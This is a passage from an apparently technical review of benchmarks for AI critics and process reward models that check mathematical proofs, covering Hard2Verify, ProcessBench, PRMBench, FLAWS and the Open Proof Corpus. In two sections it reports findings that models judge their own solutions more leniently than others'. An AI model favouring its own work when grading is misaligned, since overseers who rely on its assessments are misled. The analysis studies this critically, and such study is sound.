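The paper's chance baseline makes the first-error scores look worse than they are. Pandit and colleagues treat random guessing as 50% TPR and 50% TNR, which gives a balanced F1 of 50, and describe several graders as below chance. That baseline suits a yes-or-no verdict on one step, but in the first-error task a grader must choose among a solution's steps (9.3 on average) and "no error". A guesser who picks evenly among these options is right about 10% of the time on both sound and flawed solutions, for a balanced F1 of about 10. Guessing "no error" half the time raises TPR to 50% but lowers TNR to about 5%, so balanced F1 stays near 10. GPT-4.1's score of 21.3 is therefore above chance. Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5, which is below chance,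 because it answered "no error" so often that it located only 2 of the 158 first errors.

The scores are also less precise than their decimal places suggest. TPR in the first-error task depends on only 42 sound solutions, so each one moves it by 2.4 points. GPT-5 passed 33 of them, or 79%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 88%. Large differences, such as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, are too big for this uncertainty to explain, but a gap of a few points is weak evidence that one critic is better than another.

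### Longer reasoning and repeated votes

Critics did better on Hard2Verify when they could reason for longer. OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. From the low to the high setting, balanced F1 on step verdicts rose from 59.7 to 70.9 for the smaller model and from 61.5 to 74.6 for the larger. GPT-5's score rose by 12.3%, from about 76 to 86.

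Taking a vote over several quick judgements did not have the same effect. Pandit and colleagues drew 32 low-effort answers per solution from gpt-oss-20B, resampled groups of 4 to 16, and took the majority verdict on each step. These verdicts performed about as well as a single low-effort answer. The researchers argue that checking a proof is sequential, so several rushed readings cannot replace a careful one. The samples may also have missed the same errors, in which case more votes would not help.

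On ProcessBench, voting sometimes helped a great deal. Zheng and colleagues ran the open models with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next word, and with a majority vote over eight random samples. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 49.1 with greedy decoding and 71.5 with the vote. Even on grade-school problems, the model rejected a third of the sound solutions with greedy decoding, but only 5% with the vote. Voting can remove mistakes that vary this much from sample to sample. Some of the gain may also come from dropping greedy decoding, since the experiment changed both at once.

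The voting also affects comparisons between models. Zheng and colleagues describe QwQ-32B-Preview as competitive with GPT-4o, but they compare a vote over eight QwQ samples with a single greedy attempt by GPT-4o. When both models use greedy decoding, GPT-4o leads 61.9 to 49.1.

In the first-error task, voting can make a critic more lenient. If three of eight samples report no error, two place the first error at step 2, two at step 4 and one at step 5, choosing the most common answer gives "no error", even though five samples found one. This may have happened to Llama-3-70B on OlympiadBench, where voting raised its TPR from 42% to 92% and lowered its TNR from 21% to 12%. Its average over the whole benchmark dropped from 36.7 to 29.1.

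A critic trained to judge steps without writing out any reasoning can also perform fairly well. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) adapted an open model with about 27 billion parameters to give a probability for each possible position of the first error, in one pass and with no text. The adapted model scored 77.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 68.2 for answers read from the base model's ordinary next-word probabilities. Both methods could use up to 400 labelled examples for calibration. The researchers work for the company that built the adapted model, and they scored it on random halves of the benchmark, so a comparison with the older critics is only approximate. It would place the model above GPT-4o and below o1-mini.

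### Critics judging their own solutions

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote and judged the Hard2Verify solutions, so the benchmark can show whether a critic judges its own work differently. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each more likely to accept a valid step if they had written it. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the valid steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, while GPT-5's acceptance rate varied less with which model wrote the solution. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly every valid step whoever wrote it, as expected from a critic that accepts most steps.

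Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the invalid steps in its own solutions than in any other model's. This could reflect self-favouring, and Pandit and colleagues connect it with earlier evidence that models struggle to correct themselves. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may simply be harder to see. All three critics, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, caught the largest share of errors in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions. Isolating self-favouring would require comparing how critics treat errors of equal difficulty.

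Pandit and colleagues also examined whether checking is easier than solving. For each problem, they compared the share of steps a model got right with the share of its own steps that it judged as the experts did. The second share was nearly always higher, which they take as some grounds for optimism that a critic need not be as capable as the model it checks.

This comparison favours checking. A critic that accepts every step agrees with the experts on all the valid ones, so its checking score equals its solving score even though it has checked nothing. If it catches a few errors while rejecting few valid steps, its checking score is higher. At Claude Sonnet 4's overall rates, a critic would score higher at checking than at solving on any solution with fewer than about 95% valid steps, even though it accepts more than half of the invalid ones. The gap between GPT-5's TNR and GPT-4.1's is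 a better guide to how hard checking is, and it suggests that catching errors in frontier proofs takes a strong model.

### Inserted errors

Some benchmarks avoid the cost of expert labelling by inserting errors into sound text, so the location of each error is known in advance. But the label records where the error was inserted, not an expert's judgement of the finished text, and inserted errors may differ from those that models make on their own.

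To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain particular kinds of error, such as a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 solutions and 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent checked a tenth of the solutions and judged over 92% of the modifications correct, so several hundred items in the full set could be faulty.

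The best model score was 68.8, shared by o1-mini and an experimental reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0, though o1-mini was tested on only a sample of 394 items. Three bachelor's-level volunteers, who divided 450 items among themselves, scored 83.8. Their score doesn't show how well experts could do.

These PRMBench scores also differ from balanced F1. Song and colleagues combine two ordinary F1 scores, one for valid steps and one for invalid ones, with weights chosen to spread the models apart. This can change how the models rank. GPT-4o was right on 82.9% of valid steps and 58.2% of invalid ones, and the Gemini model on 89.0% and 49.8%. GPT-4o scores lower than the Gemini model on PRMBench, at 66.8 to 68.8, but would score higher on balanced F1, at about 68 to 64.

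PRMBench also uses a wider notion of error than validity. Two of its nine categories concern redundant and circular reasoning, and a redundant step can be perfectly true. One published example asks for a product of cosine terms, which reduces to a product of sines. GPT-4o inserted a detour that uses the formula for a *sum* of sines. One of the inserted steps just states that formula:

sin a + sin b = 2 sin((a + b)/2) cos((a − b)/2)

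The identity is true, but the step is labelled "invalid" because it does not belong in the solution. The Gemini model accepted it and lost credit. The model also accepted a step three steps later in the same detour, where the expression is evaluated incorrectly. Only this later acceptance shows a critic missing an error, since the earlier one reflects a disagreement about what counts as an error.

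This may help explain why o1-mini, which beat GPT-4o by 26 points on ProcessBench, beats it by only 2 on PRMBench. The different scoring rule and the smaller sample for o1-mini could also contribute.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors in research papers. They began with 623 papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro list each paper's main claims, then alter the text so that one claim no longer held. After filtering, 713 altered papers remained. Five models read each one as a PDF and listed up to ten suspect passages, most serious first.

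| Critic | Planted error in first passage listed | In first three | In first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

The last column partly reflects how many passages each critic listed. GPT-5 and DeepSeek Reasoner typically listed nine, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only four. The five critics' results are much closer when only the first three passages from each are counted.

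Xi and colleagues deliberately kept errors that were hard to find, so these rates don't estimate how many errors a critic would catch in ordinary papers. They first discarded errors that the model that inserted them rated too easy, then any that the same model could find when given the altered source text and told that a claim had been broken. GPT-5 found 53% of its own remaining errors at that last stage, and only about 5% of the errors it originally wrote reached the benchmark.

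GPT-5 later found, within ten passages, 31% of the errors it had missed the first time. The second search used PDFs and a looser scoring rule, which may account for part of the difference. The rest would mean that the critic can miss errors in one search that it can detect in another.

Human checks support the way the benchmark was built more than its use as a measure of agreement. Graduate-level researchers reviewed a sample of the planted errors and judged 90% of those planted by Gemini and 97% of those planted by GPT-5 to be genuine scientific errors. They also agreed closely with the automatic scoring of whether a critic had found a planted error. But nobody measured how many of the planted errors human reviewers would find. The benchmark also contains no unaltered papers, so it cannot be used to measure how often a critic raises a false alarm. Critics get no credit for finding genuine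 flaws elsewhere in a paper.

The gap between GPT-5's 9% here and its 63% TNR when asked directly for the first error on Hard2Verify therefore has little to do with its standards of validity. A Hard2Verify solution has about nine steps to choose from, while a paper has many pages of passages, and FLAWS had already removed the errors that were easiest to spot.

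## Process reward models and the labels they learn from

A critic's prompt defines what counts as an error, but a PRM learns this only from its training labels. If those labels record something other than validity, the PRM learns that instead. Step labels come mainly from people who read the steps, from a Monte Carlo procedure that tests whether a model can still reach the right answer from a given step, or from a language model prompted to judge the steps.

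PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human-labelled steps, covers only problems from MATH. When Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on it, they counted "neutral" steps as valid and removed any problem that also appears in ProcessBench. Labels can also be collected in bulk from a language model acting as a critic. A PRM trained on these labels learns to predict the critic's verdicts without writing out the reasoning, and it can pick up the critic's systematic mistakes. With Monte Carlo labels, no person or model judges the step itself.

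### What a Monte Carlo label measures

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They cut a solution off after the step in question and have a language model, the completer, finish it K times. A program then compares each final answer with the known one. The soft label is the share of successes:

soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / K

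The hard label is "good" if at least one continuation succeeds and "bad" if none does. Wang and colleagues used K = 8 and trained their PRM on hard labels, which they call "has potential" and "no potential".

Suppose the solution to Mara's shopping problem stops just after the false claim that 6 × 5 = 35. Five of eight continuations use 35 and give the wrong change. The other three recalculate, get 30 and reach the right answer of 18 dollars. The soft label is 3/8, or 0.375, and the hard label is "good", although an expert would reject the step.

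A valid step near the start of a solution to an Olympiad problem can get a wrong label if the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer. When all eight continuations fail, the soft label is 0 and the hard label is "bad", although an expert would accept the step.

In both cases the label correctly reflects the completer's chance of reaching a right answer from that point. That chance depends partly on whether the step is valid, but also on how hard the rest of the problem is and how good the completer is at finishing it or repairing mistakes. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point by distinguishing PRMs from value models, which predict future success.

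Sampling more continuations doesn't solve the problem, because it gives a better estimate of *p*, the probability that a continuation succeeds, and *p* doesn't measure whether the step is valid. If K continuations succeed independently, the hard label is "good" with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^K. A valid step with *p* = 0.05 gets a "bad" label 66% of the time when K is 8 and 4% of the time when K is 64. But a wrong step that the completer repairs one time in twenty has the same *p*, so the extra sampling also raises its chance of a "good" label from 34% to 96%.

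Monte Carlo labeling also doesn't detect missing justification. In the argument that divided Weber's mathematicians, a completer could continue from "3 divides n" as easily as if the argument had included the missing theorem. The procedure requires a final answer that a program can check, so it can't label steps in an open-ended proof.

### How often Monte Carlo labels match human ones

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared Monte Carlo labels with human labels from PRM800K's test data. Across seven completers from Alibaba's Qwen family, the hard labels matched the human ones on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. If the paper's F1 scores are standard ones, neither verdict can have made up more than about 59% of those steps, so the Monte Carlo labels were only slightly more accurate than giving every step the same verdict.

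A larger completer did not produce more accurate labels. Labels from a general model with 32 billion parameters were right on 63.1% of steps, compared with 66.5% for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. This fits the explanation above, since a stronger completer can finish more valid solutions but can also repair more invalid ones.

Different completers also give different labels. *Beyond the First Error* had two models, one based on Qwen and one on Meta's Llama, label the same 1,000 solutions. Their hard labels matched on only 79% of steps, and less often in longer solutions. Where the labels differ, at least one must be wrong, since both models judged the same text. The method also takes a lot of computing time. Labelling about a million steps in long solutions took about 23,040 A100 GPU-hours, or about 1.4 minutes per step.

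### PRM scores on ProcessBench

Wang and colleagues judged their PRM largely by its effect on final answers. With the PRM choosing among 256 solutions per problem, a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH problems was 47.0%, compared with 45.4% for a majority vote. This shows that the scores help find right answers. ProcessBench instead tests whether PRMs agree with experts about steps, and the table gives each PRM's balanced F1 on the first-error task. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

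| PRM | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |

The third row shows the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels. It scores slightly lower than Skywork's PRM on grade-school problems but more than twice as high on Olympiad ones. Skywork's PRM passes only 32% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions and locates 18% of the errors in the flawed ones.

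The last two rows are PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released in 2025 and trained on a mixture of Monte Carlo and model-written labels. The larger one scores well above GPT-4o as a critic and about ten points below o1-mini. Alibaba's Qwen team made the two PRMs and ProcessBench. Qwen models wrote the solutions the PRMs trained on and 69% of those in ProcessBench, so the benchmark is fairly similar to the PRMs' training data.

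### Qwen's comparison of label sources

The PRMs in that table differ in base model and training method as well as in labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, Zhang and colleagues trained 7B PRMs on four datasets. Two contain the same 860,000 solutions, one labelled by the Monte Carlo method and the other by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general chat model. The others are the public Math-Shepherd dataset and PRM800K.

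| Source of labels | Samples | TPR, Omni-MATH | TNR, Omni-MATH | Balanced F1, ProcessBench average | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 95.0 | 4.0 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen) | 860,000 | 54.4 | 12.1 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model | 860,000 | 95.4 | 22.3 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 86.3 | 29.8 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The human labels produced the PRM that agreed best with experts, even though they were the fewest and covered only MATH problems. The two middle rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions. There, the PRM trained on the language model's labels scored 6 points higher than the one trained on Monte Carlo labels. The human labels were for different solutions, so part of their lead could come from the solutions rather than the labelling.

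The order changes on GSM8K, where the PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels scored 74.0, against 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for model-written ones. A completer can usually finish a grade-school problem from a valid step, so failure is better evidence of a wrong step than it is on harder problems. Monte Carlo labels therefore work best on easy problems, where there is the least need for experts.

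The two sets of Monte Carlo labels led to different mistakes on hard problems. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels accepted nearly everything, while the one trained on Qwen's rejected almost half of the sound Omni-MATH solutions. Both had a low true negative rate (TNR), so neither leniency nor harshness alone explains the fault in the labels.

Accuracy on final answers is a poor substitute for expert labels, as the last column of the table shows. In the best-of-8 test, the PRM picks one of eight solutions to each problem, and the pick counts as right if its final answer is correct. The four PRMs score within 1.6 points of one another, with the one trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels first and the one trained on human labels third. None of them beats a simple majority vote, which scores 66.2%. The test can even lower a good grader's score, because a PRM may lose credit for rejecting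 a solution that has a correct answer but a faulty step.

ProcessBench has 521 solutions that reach a correct answer despite an error. Zhang and colleagues trained one 7B model separately on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels and on PRM800K's human labels. The Math-Shepherd version located 19 of the 521 first errors (4%), and the PRM800K version located 174 (33%). On MATH, the Math-Shepherd version found 18.9% of all first errors but only 9.6% of those in solutions with correct answers, while the PRM800K version found 48.0% and 50.0%. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels thus seems to miss more errors when the final answer is correct, as one would expect from what the labels measure, but one trained on human labels does not.

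### The consensus filter

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources, keeping a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the language model's labels marked the first error in the same place. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions met this condition. A PRM trained on those solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the language model's labels.

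The filter works because the two sources tend to fail for different reasons. If a completer repairs 6 × 5 = 35, the step looks good, but a model that reads the step will probably detect the arithmetic error. A valid step on a hard problem may get eight failed continuations and still look fine to a reader. The filter removes a solution when only one source is wrong, so the remaining errors are those the two sources share, such as a gap in justification that each misses.

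The two released Qwen PRMs were trained on filtered data, and both agree with experts more often than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which helped filter that data. On ProcessBench, the PRMs score 73.5 and 78.3, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores 61.2 as a critic. A PRM can therefore outperform its labeller, perhaps because filtering removes many of the labeller's mistakes. The PRMs also started from models specialised in mathematics, which may account for some of the gain.

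The filter discards solutions on which two graders disagree, much as ProcessBench discarded solutions on which its annotators disagreed. Contested steps are therefore scarcer in both the training data and the test, so the PRM's score of 78.3 is little evidence of how it would handle them.

Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter rules for turning Monte Carlo estimates into hard labels. Requiring at least four successes out of eight would correctly fail the step with 35 in it. But raising the threshold made the PRMs worse, both on ProcessBench and at choosing answers, and "any success" was the best rule they tested. This is probably because a higher threshold mislabels more valid steps on hard problems than it catches repaired errors. Hard labels also clearly outperformed soft ones after filtering, though not before. Soft labels give a valid step a value below 1 whenever the completer might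 fail later.

### Turning scores into verdicts

Someone has to choose the threshold that turns a PRM's scores into verdicts. For most of the PRMs on ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues used the model's own prediction of "correct" or "incorrect". Skywork's PRMs give only a score, so the team tried different thresholds, kept the one with the highest balanced F1 on the GSM8K problems, and used it for the harder problems too.

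A threshold chosen on easy problems may be wrong for hard ones, even if the PRM scores every valid step above every invalid one within each problem. Suppose its scores track the chance of reaching the right answer. On an easy problem, valid steps score about 0.9 and invalid ones about 0.4, so a threshold of 0.6 separates them. On a hard problem, valid steps score about 0.3 and invalid ones about 0.05. The 0.6 threshold rejects all of these steps, although a threshold of 0.15 would separate them.

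Longer sound solutions are also more likely to be rejected, because a solution passes only if the PRM accepts every step. If a PRM wrongly rejects 3% of valid steps and these mistakes are independent, a sound five-step solution passes 86% of the time and a nine-step one 76%. Those lengths are close to the averages for sound solutions in ProcessBench, which are 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench.

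For Skywork's PRMs, though, the choice of threshold mattered less than these examples suggest. Zheng and colleagues also scored each PRM using the best threshold for each problem set, and Skywork-PRM-7B's average rose only from 42.1 to 43.9. On OlympiadBench, the new threshold let through 48% of sound solutions instead of 32%, but the PRM located only 18.9% of errors, up from 17.9%. The old threshold had made the PRM reject too many sound solutions, but it wasn't the reason the PRM missed errors.

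### The fall on Hard2Verify

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the first-error task of Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues chose a new threshold for each PRM using 100 solutions from Hard2Verify, so the gap can't be caused by a threshold carried over from easier problems. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best combined result on three tasks. The first-error score might have been somewhat higher with a threshold chosen for that task alone.

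| PRM | TPR, steps | TNR, steps | Balanced F1, steps | TPR, first error | TNR, first error | Balanced F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 55.6 | 28.1 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 87.1 | 28.0 | 42.4 | 44.4 | 25.6 | 32.5 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 80.0 | 48.4 | 60.3 | 27.8 | 24.4 | 26.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 51.6 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 17.7 | 5.5 | 8.4 |

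The percentages for the first three PRMs fit a test set of 18 sound and 82 flawed solutions, so these PRMs were apparently scored on the 100 solutions left after tuning. The 72B model's TPR of 55.6% would then be 10 of the 18 sound solutions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 75%. Differences of a few points between PRMs mean little on a sample this small. Sampling error can't explain the fall in balanced F1 from 78.3, because even with TPR and TNR both at the top of their intervals, balanced F1 would be about 51.

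UniversalPRM-7B has the best balanced F1 on single steps because it catches nearly half of the invalid ones, but it also rejects a fifth of the valid ones. Proofs have about nine steps each, so the model rejects at least one step in most sound proofs and passes only 5 of the 18.

Part of the fall must come from the harder material, since many critics' scores fell too. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which helped to filter the training data, drops from 61.2 to 16.4. The training labels may also have contributed to the PRMs' fall. Zhang and colleagues began with problems whose final answers were known, whereas most Hard2Verify problems are open-ended. Hard2Verify's experts also reject true claims that have too little support, which Monte Carlo labels can't identify. The 72B PRM accepts 78% of the steps that the experts reject, which is consistent with having learned a looser standard. This explanation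 remains a guess because the benchmark doesn't record which invalid steps were false and which were only under-justified.

### Steps that are wrong and later corrected

Reasoning models often make a mistake and then correct it in the same solution. A PRM trained only on steps up to the first error has seen few examples of the steps that follow one. *Beyond the First Error* tested three PRMs on two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one without errors and one with errors that were corrected later in the solution.

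| PRM | Accuracy, no errors | Accuracy, repaired errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The paper treats the lower figures as a weakness of the PRMs, so it apparently counts accepting a repaired solution as correct. Under ProcessBench's convention, a PRM should reject the solution and identify the original error. Math-Shepherd's PRM would then look best in the last column, provided it identified the right step when it rejected the solutions. The experiment shows that repaired errors affect PRMs, but whether they should depends on the convention used.

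A test on single steps avoids some of this ambiguity. It uses 800 solutions labeled by a combination of OpenAI's o1 and human annotators. A mistaken step is labeled invalid even if a later step corrects it, and the correcting step is labeled valid. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 97% of the valid steps, but only 63% of the steps it accepted were valid, which gave it an ordinary F1 of 0.77. A grader that accepted every step could have scored as much as 0.76, so the PRM's high acceptance rate is little evidence that it can distinguish valid steps from invalid ones. Math-Shepherd's and Skywork's PRMs instead rejected too many steps, accepting fewer than 40% of the valid ones.

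The paper's PRM learned from model-written labels that follow the same rules. It accepted 81% of the valid steps, and 85% of the steps it accepted were valid (F1 = 0.83). These scores only partly measure agreement with people, because o1 helped set the reference labels.

The paper also compares PRMs trained on model-written and Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions, but only by final-answer accuracy. When the PRMs chose among 64 solutions for each of 500 MATH problems, accuracy was 78.6% with model-written labels and 76.0% with Monte Carlo labels. These results don't show which PRM would agree more often with experts.

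### How people rated model-written labels

The quality of model-written labels depends heavily on the model. For *Beyond the First Error*, people with bachelor's and graduate degrees checked the labels that three models gave to the test solutions. They approved 66.8% of GPT-4o's labels, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 96.3% of o1's.

These are approval rates, so o1's 96.3% is not an estimate of how often o1 and a mathematician would agree if neither saw the other's work. The checkers saw the correct answer along with the model's verdict and its reasons, and a persuasive explanation could have led them to approve a verdict they would not have reached themselves. But they also had to mark a label wrong if either the verdict or the reason was unsound, so some correct verdicts with bad explanations counted against the model. The 24-point gap between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is still probably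 too large to be an artefact of the checking.

### Training without human step labels

Some methods use no step labels and learn only from whether whole solutions reach the right answer. EurusPRM, from early 2025, derives its step scores from an outcome reward model, which learns to rate complete solutions. Its two versions score 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench, about the same as Math-Shepherd's PRM. The later version accepts only 18% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions and locates 26% of the errors.

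An ordinary outcome reward model can do better than EurusPRM. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B each solution one step at a time, scored every partial solution as if it were complete, and got a balanced F1 of 38.9. A model trained only on final answers can therefore learn some ability to find errors, though far less than the PRM trained on human labels. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B is about ten times the size of EurusPRM, so its higher score doesn't show that its method is better.

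Some PRMs trained on step labels also seem to depend heavily on the final answer. Math-Shepherd's PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B and both versions of EurusPRM each gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the final answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues found this much less often in their own PRMs.

In 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed a method that tries to correct Monte Carlo labels without asking people. First, a language model checks whether each successful continuation succeeded by revising the step under test. If so, the success no longer counts. The three continuations that repaired Mara's notebook sum would become failures, and the label would change from "good" to "bad". With this correction, labels matched the human ones on 66.7% to 71.0% of steps, depending on the completer and the checking model.

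That correction doesn't fix the label of a valid step whose continuations all fail. Xie and colleagues therefore train a PRM on the corrected labels and have it score its own training data. They replace a label with the PRM's score wherever the two differ by more than a set amount, then retrain the PRM and repeat the process.

They measured agreement with experts as well as accuracy on final answers:

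| Training method | TPR, OlympiadBench | TNR, OlympiadBench | Balanced F1, ProcessBench average | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels | 60.1 | 12.6 | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| With repaired successes removed | 61.2 | 22.5 | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| With repeated relabelling as well | 60.5 | 35.8 | 57.4 | 75.9 |

The final PRM scores 57.4, slightly above the 56.5 of the one that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels. On OlympiadBench, all the improvement came from catching more errors. The PRM still rejected about 40% of the sound solutions, even though the relabelling was meant to correct Monte Carlo labels that had wrongly marked valid steps as bad.

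## AI and expert marks for whole competition proofs

Step labels are slow to produce, and most experts who grade AI-written proofs give one mark to the whole proof. The mark is either pass/fail or a score from 0 to 7, as at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Thousands of proofs now have such marks, so researchers can compare AI graders with experts on more proofs than step labels allow, but the marks give less information about how either judged the steps.

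### What a mark shows about the steps

If an expert and an AI grader both pass a proof, they agree that no step fails badly, though they may still differ over small gaps, which most marking rules tolerate. If both fail it, they agree that something is wrong but may disagree about where.

Suppose a six-step proof is sound except that step 2 divides by a number that could be zero. A human expert fails the proof for that error. An AI grader accepts step 2 but also fails the proof, because it wrongly judges that step 5 uses a theorem whose conditions don't hold. Their marks match, even though the grader missed the real error and rejected a valid step.

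On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 rejected nearly all the flawed proofs, but the first step it objected to often differed from the experts'. Matching scores on a 0-to-7 scale can also hide disagreement about steps, since two markers can each award 3 points for different parts of a proof. Most of the proofs in the main datasets below failed, so much of the agreement on them is agreement that a proof is flawed, which doesn't show that the markers found the same error.

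### Pass or fail in the Open Proof Corpus

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, collected 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. The 13 human graders had all competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a written reason. They had an official solution when one was available, and their instructions defined which omissions a correct proof could contain. The graders marked 43% of the proofs correct.

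Two graders marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If that sample had the same share of passes as the whole corpus, Cohen's kappa was about 0.80. Dekoninck and colleagues also estimated that a single grader is wrong about 5% of the time. If two graders err independently with probability *p*, they agree with probability (1 − *p*)² + *p*², which equals 0.904 when *p* is about 5%. The true error rate is higher if graders tend to overlook the same errors.

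The team's coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one grader had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. The mathematicians in Weber's study mostly disagreed over a gap they had all seen. The corpus may have had fewer such disputes because its instructions specified how much a proof could leave out.

The team tested AI graders on 292 of the proofs, of which 36% were correct, and on another 560 proofs from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The table shows the percentage of proofs on which each grader matched the human verdict.

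| Grader | 292 proofs, one attempt | 292 proofs, majority of five | 560 undergraduate proofs, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3 | 90.8 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | 88.1 | 70.9 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 85.3 | 83.8 |
| OPC-R1-8B | 83.8 | 88.1 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 75.0 | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4 | 60.8 | not reported |

Newer models have since replaced all the commercial ones in the table. The team trained OPC-R1-8B, a small open model, on the corpus's human verdicts. Training raised its single-attempt agreement by 13 points on the 292 proofs, which resemble the training data, but by only 3 points on the undergraduate proofs. A grader that failed every proof would have scored 64%, slightly better than GPT-4.1.

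GPT-5 agreed with a human grader about as often as a second human did, but the two figures come from different proofs. The human figure covers roughly 500 proofs from the whole corpus. About a fifth of those date from a pilot phase, before the team had finished revising the instructions, which may have lowered the human figure a little. The similarity also may not hold for undergraduate mathematics, where GPT-5's agreement was about 6 points lower and there is no separate human figure.

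The experiment also tested whether critics would agree with experts more often if they had the official solution, a question ProcessBench and Hard2Verify left open. Having the solution made little difference. GPT-5 went from 89.3% to 89.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 85.4% to 82.7%, and o3, another OpenAI reasoning model, from 83.1% to 85.9%. None of these changes was statistically significant. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that having seen a problem's solution in training would give a grader little advantage. But most of the problems are public, so the test can't show whether the solutions were unhelpful or the models already knew them.

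Four models graded their own proofs and one another's, and three of them were least accurate when grading their own. o3 agreed with the human graders on 77% of its own proofs and on 85% to 88% of the other models' proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human graders on 92% of o3's proofs, so those proofs weren't simply harder to judge. This is clearer evidence of a problem with self-grading than Hard2Verify provided.

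### Whether AI summaries swayed the human graders

After several hundred proofs, the team began showing its human graders an o4-mini summary of each proof. The summary listed possible gaps and missing steps but gave no verdict. The graders said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. The summaries could also have biased their verdicts towards the AI's, which would inflate every later measure of agreement between the two.

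To check whether the summaries had introduced bias, the team compared how often o4-mini, acting as a grader, agreed with the humans before and after the change. The team found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had not introduced bias.

That rules out a large effect but not a small one. If the earlier period had 400 proofs and o4-mini agreed with the humans on 84% of them, a rise of less than about 4 points would not have been significant. The team also added harder competitions when the models were doing too well, which could have hidden a rise in agreement. Showing the summaries for a random half of the proofs would have been a better test. The summaries may also have raised agreement between the human graders, as the models' suggestions may have done in AgentProcessBench. The team did leave the summaries out of its experiments in which an AI grader chose the best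 of several proofs.

### Averages that match and verdicts that don't

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) presents IMO-Bench, a Google DeepMind test suite that includes 60 proof problems, half basic and half advanced. Experts marked each of the models' proofs from 0 to 7. ProofAutoGrader, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted with a reference solution and guidelines for the problem, marked the same proofs but could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7.

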